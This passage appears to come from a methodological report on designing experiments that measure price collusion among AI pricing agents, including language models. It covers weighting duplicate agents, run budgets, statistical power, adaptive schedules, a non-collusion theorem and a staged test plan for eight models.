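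Their argument against the agents of Calvano and colleagues is weaker. They say that no designer acting alone would let exploration decline over time. But all 1,000 options in their meta-game keep the exploration rate constant, so designers in it can't choose declining exploration. A more basic problem, which they acknowledge, is that researchers don't know what algorithms companies use, so even a meta-game with a million pairings can leave out the product that most firms buy.

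### Duplicate entries

Another weakness of equal weighting is that the result depends on how many versions of each agent are in the pool, even when the extra versions add no new information about how any model behaves. Suppose a researcher adds a second release of GPT to Lee's matrix and it behaves exactly like the first. GPT then makes up 40 percent of the five equally weighted entries, and the estimate falls from 0.37 to 0.24. Adding a second copy of Gemini instead would raise the estimate from 0.37 to 0.48.

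This can easily happen by accident. A provider may sell several versions of one model, and a researcher can produce hundreds of similar Q-learning agents by changing the random seed.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a method called Nash averaging for the same problem in contests with winners and losers. In their example, agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 percent of the time, so all three have the same average score. Adding a second copy of C gives A two opponents that it loses to and B two that it beats, so B appears to be the best agent and A the worst.

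Nash averaging instead weights opponents by the equilibrium of a game in which two imaginary players each pick an agent and try to win with it. With three agents, the equilibrium is to pick each one a third of the time. With the extra copy of C, A and B keep their thirds, and the two copies of C can divide the remaining third in any way. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which spreads the weight most evenly. Each copy of C then gets a sixth, and all the agents have equal scores again.

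The guarantee holds only for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Pricing is not such a game, since both firms gain when prices rise from the competitive level. Luo and colleagues use the highest-entropy rule for their pricing meta-games, but the guaranteed protection against copies does not apply there.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a non-zero-sum game can have several separate equilibria with different payoffs. Adding a copy doesn't change those payoffs, but it can change which equilibrium a rule selects.

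A small change to Lee's table shows how. Suppose DeepSeek's self-play score were 0.43, its value on the second day of the experiment, and the other scores stayed the same. There would then be three equilibria in which both sides use the same mixture:

| Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | Collusion index | Entropy | Entropy with a second copy of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 72% | 0% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.09 |
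| 52% | 0% | 48% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 56% | 4% | 39% | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The highest-entropy rule selects the last mixture, so the estimate is 0.68. If a second copy of Claude joins the pool, the first mixture can split its 72 percent between two entries, which gives it the highest entropy and raises the estimate to 0.84. Equilibrium weights are also sensitive to measurement error, since changing one self-play score in this example created two of the three equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that equilibria can jump in this way even in zero-sum games.

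Marris and colleagues offer a rating that, in any game, stays the same when exact copies of an agent are added. It measures how much a player would lose by committing to one agent in advance instead of following a joint plan that assigns agents to all the players. The method selects the plans that make this loss as large as possible, and the resulting ratings are unique. But several plans can produce the same ratings while putting different weights on the table's cells, so the method can rank pricing agents without determining how much they collude on average.

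Real pools are more likely to contain near-copies, such as the agents with learning rates of 0.3 and 0.4 in the finer test by Luo and colleagues, than exact copies. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, point out that guarantees for exact copies offer no protection once a copy differs slightly from the original. They instead measure how similar the entries are and make similar ones share their weight, so that adding a near-copy mainly affects its close neighbours. The user has to supply the measure of similarity, which for pricing agents could be the difference between their prices against the same set of opponents. Product names would be a worse guide, since two prompts were enough to make copies of GPT-4 charge clearly different prices.

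Removing the influence of copies is not always right. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a method which ignores copies leaves users no way to give more weight to tests that matter more, and that Nash averaging may judge agents on only a few tests. The first objection applies to collusion. If five vendors sell pricing tools built on the same model, five near-identical entries may reflect how often firms meet that model, so an estimate of the harm to buyers should count all five in proportion to their sales. If the five entries are there only because a researcher saved five versions of one agent, they should share the weight of one.

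## How many pairings and runs a budget can cover

Most tables of pairings are incomplete, and weighting the results differently can't make up for the missing pairings. Lee, for example, tested 11 of the 35 markets that four models can form. The number of possible markets grows so quickly that researchers have to choose which ones to run, how often and for how long.

### Counting markets, calls and hours

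If firms differ only in the model they use, it matters how many firms use each model but not which firms they are. With $k$ models and $n$ firms, the number of different markets is

$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}$$

The formula includes the homogeneous markets. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) applies the same count to teams of agents. For two teams of three agents, where each agent has three possible actions, the payoff table is 10 by 10 instead of 27 by 27.

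The table assumes 20 runs of 200 periods for each market, with one model call per firm per period:

| Models | Two-firm markets | Model calls | Four-firm markets | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 80,000 | 35 | 560,000 |
| 8 | 36 | 288,000 | 330 | 5.3 million |
| 10 | 55 | 440,000 | 715 | 11.4 million |
| 20 | 210 | 1.7 million | 8,855 | 142 million |

Lee's 11 markets took 176,000 calls. At the list prices and average reply lengths Lee reports, the replies cost about $36. If each prompt was around 1,000 tokens, the prompts added about $70.

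Stronger models cost much more. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, report an average cost of 7.94 cents per turn in Kaggle's Game Arena, where language models play games against one another. At that price, Lee's experiment would have cost about $14,000, the 55 two-firm markets for ten models would cost $35,000, and the 715 four-firm markets would cost more than $900,000.

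Time can be a tighter limit than money. Periods within a run have to happen one after another, although separate runs can happen in parallel. Lee used the providers' servers and finished each half of the experiment in under three hours. Keppo and colleagues ran an open model on their own machines and needed 2,235 hours for 100 runs. A full run of 1,000 periods took two to three days, so they stopped at ten runs per condition. The 30 runs with three to five sellers took more than half the total time.

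### Longer runs or more runs

A collusion index can vary between runs, because one market settles at a high price and another at a low one, and within a run, because prices keep moving. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between runs, $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between 50-period segments of the same run, $R$ the number of runs and $m$ the number of segments scored in each, the standard error of a market's average is roughly

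$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m}{R}}$$

Scoring more of each run reduces only the error that comes from variation within runs. In Lee's eleven markets, 75 to 99 percent of the variance was between runs. In the all-Gemini market, the between-run variance was 0.149 and the within-run variance was only 0.001. With 20 runs, the standard error is about 0.09, so the average of 0.72 is uncertain by about 0.17 in either direction.

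The next table compares three ways to spend 5,000 periods on one market. The market with all four models had the largest within-run share of the eleven, so it should benefit most from a longer scoring window:

| Runs | Periods per run | Periods scored | Standard error, all Gemini | Standard error, all four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 250 | Last 100 | 0.086 | 0.114 |
| 25 | 200 | Last 50 | 0.077 | 0.109 |
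| 50 | 100 | Last 50 | 0.055 | 0.077 |

Many short runs give the most precise average, but they may end before the market has settled. In the market with all four models, the average index was 0.15 over the last 100 periods and 0.02 over the last 50, so it must have been about 0.28 in periods 101 to 150. If every run had stopped at period 150, the mixing effect for that market would have been about −0.12 instead of −0.38.

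Lee used a pilot with 300-period runs to check that 200 periods were enough, but the pilot covered only homogeneous markets. A better pilot would include the mixed markets that seem least likely to settle.

Keppo and colleagues stopped each run once prices looked stable, which saves time. But Lee's pilot showed that such a rule would have cut off late price changes more often for some models than for others, which would have biased comparisons between models.

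### How many runs a mixing effect needs

A mixing effect combines three averages, so it is noisier than any one of them. If each market has $R$ runs with variance $\sigma^2$, the standard error of a two-model mixing effect is $\sqrt{1.5\,\sigma^2/R}$.

The average variance in Lee's markets was about 0.24. With 20 runs per market, the standard error of a mixing effect is then 0.13. To have an 80 percent chance of being detected at the 5 percent level, an effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error, or 0.38 here. Lee's estimates for two-model markets ranged from −0.36 to +0.25, so 20 runs were too few to detect most effects of that size reliably. Detecting an effect of 0.20 would take about 71 runs per market, and an effect of 0.10 would take more than 280. These figures are rough because outcomes in many of the markets clustered around two or three values instead of following a bell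 curve.

If the aim is instead one average over all possible markets, testing more markets with fewer runs each can give a more precise estimate. Suppose Lee had chosen the 11 markets at random from the 35, and the other 24 varied about as much. The standard error of the overall average would be about 0.10, mostly because of the 24 untested markets. Running all 35 markets six times each would take ten fewer runs in total and reduce the standard error to about 0.03. However, six runs would give little information about any particular market.

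### Many tests and shared agents

Ten models form 45 mixed pairs. If none of them had a real mixing effect, testing each at the 5 percent level would produce about two false positives on average. Holm's correction, which Lee used, guards against this by comparing the smallest of the 45 p-values with 0.05/45, or about 0.001, the next smallest with 0.05/44, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Under the strictest threshold, detecting an effect of 0.20 takes about 150 runs per market instead of 71. A researcher who names a few important pairs in advance needs a smaller correction.

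Mixing effects that involve the same model share a baseline. If chance makes the all-DeepSeek average too low, every mixing effect that involves DeepSeek looks too high. Extra runs of the homogeneous markets are therefore a good use of the budget, because each of those markets is used in several comparisons.

Trained agents create a stronger link between cells, because an agent that has learned an unusual response uses it in every pairing it plays. Suppose half of the variation between pairings comes from the individual agents and half from the particular combination. With twenty agents, the average over all 190 mixed pairs is only about as precise as an average over 19 unrelated pairs. A confidence interval that treats the 190 results as independent would be about a third as wide as it should be.

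The usual remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling agents instead of cells. A researcher can also train new agents for each pairing, but for Q-learning that may take millions of extra training periods.

Repeated runs of the same language model are independent as long as the provider doesn't change the model. Lee ran every market on both days of the experiment, so an overnight change would have affected all the markets that used the model. Shuffling labels only within each day gave almost the same p-values.

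### Schedules that leave out pairings

The cheapest design tests one agent against a panel of others. With ten models, this takes ten two-firm markets, nine against the other models and one in self-play. Measuring the mixing effects also requires self-play for the other nine models, which brings the total to 19. This design suits a vendor that wants to check its own product, but it leaves the other 36 mixed pairs untested, and any of them could be more collusive.

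Testing random pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the average over the pool, but it can easily miss a rare problem. If only one of 45 mixed pairs is dangerous and a researcher tests 15 at random, the chance of missing it is two thirds.

Eschenbaum and colleagues matched trained agents by run number, which tested only 250 of the 62,500 possible pairings between two of their cost levels. Each agent appears only once in a cell, so the 250 results are independent. But with one result per agent, it's impossible to tell whether a high score came from the agent or from its partner.

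A balanced incomplete schedule gives every agent the same number of partners. Ten models with four partners each need 20 mixed pairs instead of 45. A simpler version of the additive model for rotated line-ups gives each model a single tendency, $a_i$:

$$\Delta_{ij} = a_i + a_j$$

The researcher can then estimate all ten tendencies and predict the untested pairs. The schedule should not split the models into two groups and test only pairs with one model from each. The data could not determine the tendencies in that case, because raising every tendency in one group and lowering every tendency in the other by the same amount would leave the predictions for the tested pairs unchanged. Even with a good schedule, the predictions miss untested pairs that collude far more than their members' tendencies suggest.

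### Schedules that adapt to early results

A researcher can also choose which pairing to run next from the results so far. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) develops a method of doing this for α-Rank, which ranks combinations of agents by how much time a hypothetical process spends on each. In that process, players keep switching to agents that earn more. In the version used in the paper, only the direction of each profit difference matters, not its size.

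Their algorithm, ResponseGraphUCB, works as follows:

1. List every comparison in which one player switches agents and the other players don't.
2. Run a combination from a comparison that is still undecided, and update the confidence interval for each player's profit.
3. Remove a comparison from the list once its two intervals no longer overlap.
4. Stop when the list is empty.

This avoids wasting runs on clear differences, but close contests can use up the budget. In a test with ten soccer-playing agents and 900 comparisons, the stricter versions of the algorithm used all 100,000 permitted games without finishing. When the permitted error rate was low, most of the games went to very few combinations. Pricing agents could cause the same problem. Claude and Gemini usually earned the same when Lee paired them, so the algorithm might use most of its runs to determine which earns more, even though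 buyers pay a high price either way.

Rowland and colleagues also give a formula for how many runs guarantee a correct result without adaptive sampling. Suppose ten agents play in two-firm markets, all profits lie between −1 and 1 on the scale of the collusion index, and the smallest difference in any comparison is 0.1. By the formula, more than 6,600 runs of every combination are needed to be 90 percent sure that every comparison is right. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer runs may be enough in practice, but 20 runs are far too few for that guarantee.

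In *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021) choose the run that should most reduce uncertainty about the final ranking. Their program keeps a range of plausible payoff tables, simulates possible results for each pairing and calculates how much each result would narrow the range of rankings. Choosing one run in a game with 16 combinations took 80,000 ranking calculations. That much computation is reasonable if a single run takes days, as it did for Keppo and colleagues.

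A more recent system already runs at scale in Game Arena. Plomecka and colleagues set a target number of matches for each pair of models and lower it when they are more than 95 percent confident which model is stronger. This saved 61.9 percent of matches in the eight games without teams. A counting error overstated the savings in the two team games. They also cite 2026 tests of adaptive schedules in which Elo, the chess rating system, was a reliable baseline.

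None of these papers applies its method to collusion. All three methods are designed to rank agents, which is the wrong goal when testing for collusion. GPT earned less than its partner in all three of Lee's two-model markets that included it. A scheduler that stops once it has identified the weaker model would therefore give those markets few runs, although their collusion indices were among the most variable in the experiment.

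If the aim is instead to estimate a weighted average of the collusion index across markets, each market should get runs in proportion to its weight times its standard deviation. With equal weights on Lee's eleven markets, 187 runs divided this way would have been as precise as the actual 220. The saving is modest, and poor estimates of the standard deviations from a small pilot could erase it. In the all-Gemini market, much of the variance comes from four runs that ended far above the monopoly price. If such runs occur 20 percent of the time, a pilot of five runs has a one in three chance of including none.

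### Filling gaps by calculation

Matrix completion estimates the missing cells of a table from the cells that have results. It relies on similar agents getting similar results, so that a few numbers per agent can describe the whole table. The table's rank, $r$, is how many numbers each agent needs. Du, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion*, show that roughly $n\,r\log n$ cells, up to a constant factor, are enough to evaluate $n$ agents well. In three synthetic and twelve real-world games, evaluations based on a few cells were comparable to those based on the full table. The study aimed to rank agents, not to measure collusion.

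The savings come mainly in large tables. Carissimo and colleagues filled a table of a million cells. If its rank were 5 and the constant were 1, about 35,000 cells would be enough. With ten agents and a rank of 2, the same formula gives 46 cells out of 100, which saves little if the table is symmetric, because it then has only 55 different cells.

Lee's results allow a small test of the formula $\Delta_{ij} = a_i + a_j$. When fitted to any five of the six two-model markets, it predicts the collusion index of the sixth to within 0.13. For Gemini with Claude, the most collusive pairing, it predicts 0.80, and the actual index was 0.92.

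The same formula fails for self-play. Fitted to all six mixed markets, it predicts 1.27 for the all-Gemini market (actual 0.72), which is impossible because the index can't exceed 1. It predicts 0.48 for the all-Claude market (actual 0.79). Six markets are too few to support a general rule, but these results suggest that researchers should run every self-play market and save money by running only some of the mixed ones. An untested pair could still be an exception to the pattern.

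### A theorem in place of runs

For some algorithms, a proof can replace simulations. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, study "domination-avoiding" learning agents. In the long run, such an agent, whatever its rivals do, almost never charges a price when some other price would have earned more in almost every period so far.

When two of these agents compete, they eliminate high prices step by step. The highest prices earn less than a somewhat lower price whatever the rival charges, so both agents eventually drop them. The same is then true of the next highest prices, and the agents drop those too. Very low prices disappear in the same way. In a two-firm logit market with equal costs and quality, only prices within two price steps of the competitive price remain. The 15 prices in the original experiment by Calvano and colleagues were about 0.04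 apart, so the price index could not stay above about 0.17.

Nisan and Zerah prove that many standard methods qualify, some with a standard adjustment for play without a fixed end. These include Exp3, fictitious play, multiplicative weights (which gradually favours prices that have earned more) and every method that minimizes internal regret, the kind of guarantee behind BM-RM. They still qualify if they keep a separate record for each of a limited number of situations, such as the previous period's prices. Four such algorithms form ten pairings, including self-play, and a researcher who only needs long-run prices in this market could skip all ten.

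The proof doesn't establish how long the process takes, and two copies of BM-RM needed about four million periods in the round robin by Bichler and colleagues. The general result about dropping bad choices holds for any number of agents, but the step from that result to competitive prices covers only two identical firms. Markets with four firms or with unequal costs would need a further proof.

Q-learning that values future profit doesn't meet the theorem's definition, because the agent can keep charging a price that earns less today if it has learned that a cut leads to lower profits later. The theorem also can't be relied on for language models, because no finite set of tests can establish that a model meets the definition against every possible rival.

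A vendor's claim that its algorithm minimizes regret isn't enough either. External regret, the weaker and more common standard, compares an agent's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Nisan and Zerah show that two agents can meet this standard while keeping prices arbitrarily high in a market where buyers must buy something.

The theorem does not cover pairs with only one domination-avoiding agent, because its argument depends on both firms dropping the high prices. Suppose the rival always charges the monopoly price of 1.92. The most profitable reply is about 1.66, and every other price earns less in every period, so the domination-avoiding agent settles near 1.66. Both prices stay well above the competitive price of 1.47. Nisan and Zerah cite earlier work that found high prices in several cases where only one agent minimized regret.

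The definition still caps one of the two prices. On the original 15-price menu, charging more than about 1.70 earns less than charging 1.70, whatever the rival charges. A domination-avoiding agent would therefore almost never charge more than that in the long run, even against a rival that tries to keep prices high. But the definition doesn't cap the rival's price, so a researcher still has to run these pairings.

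### A plan for eight models and 720 runs

Eight language models form 36 two-firm markets, and 720 runs would cover each one 20 times. But that design would be able to detect only very large mixing effects. With Lee's average variance and a correction for 28 tests, an effect would have to be about 0.53 for an 80 percent chance of detection. A plan in stages makes better use of the same number of runs:

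| Stage | Markets | Runs per market | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of every two-firm market | 36 | 8 | 288 |
| New runs of four chosen mixed pairs | 4 | 45 | 180 |
| New runs of every self-play market | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| Four-firm markets | 14 | 6 | 84 |
| Reserve for failed runs | | | 8 |

At 200 periods per run, the plan takes about 320,000 model calls. A short pilot should first test whether 200 periods are enough, especially for mixed markets. Each stage should run over at least two days, and each day should include runs from every market in the stage.

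The survey gives the average index for the whole pool, with a standard error of about 0.03 if the eight models have equal shares. It also identifies pairs to examine more closely. The researcher should write down the rule for choosing them before seeing any results. For example, the rule could select the two mixed pairs with the highest index and the two others with the largest mixing effects in either direction.

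The tests of those four pairs should use only the new runs, because luck probably inflated the top survey scores. The self-play markets also need new runs, because a baseline that is unusually low by chance can make a mixing effect look large. With four tests instead of 28, each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.36.

The four-firm stage checks whether the two-firm results carry over to larger markets. Eight models can form 70 four-firm markets in which every firm uses a different model. If the models are A to H, these 14 are enough to put every group of three models together exactly once:

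- ABCD, ABEF, ABGH, ACEG, ACFH, ADEH, ADFG
- EFGH, CDGH, CDEF, BDFH, BDEG, BCFG, BCEH

Each model appears in seven of the 14 markets, and each pair of models meets in three. Comparing the markets with and without a given model shows whether its presence tends to raise prices or stop them from settling, as GPT's did in Lee's experiment. Six runs are too few for a firm conclusion about any single line-up, and no line-up has two firms using the same model.

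The survey is the plan's main weakness. With eight runs per market, each mixing effect has a standard error of about 0.21, so the survey could easily fail to select a pair with a real effect of 0.30. A researcher who already suspects a particular pair, perhaps because two large competitors use those models, should reserve one of the four places for it before the survey begins.
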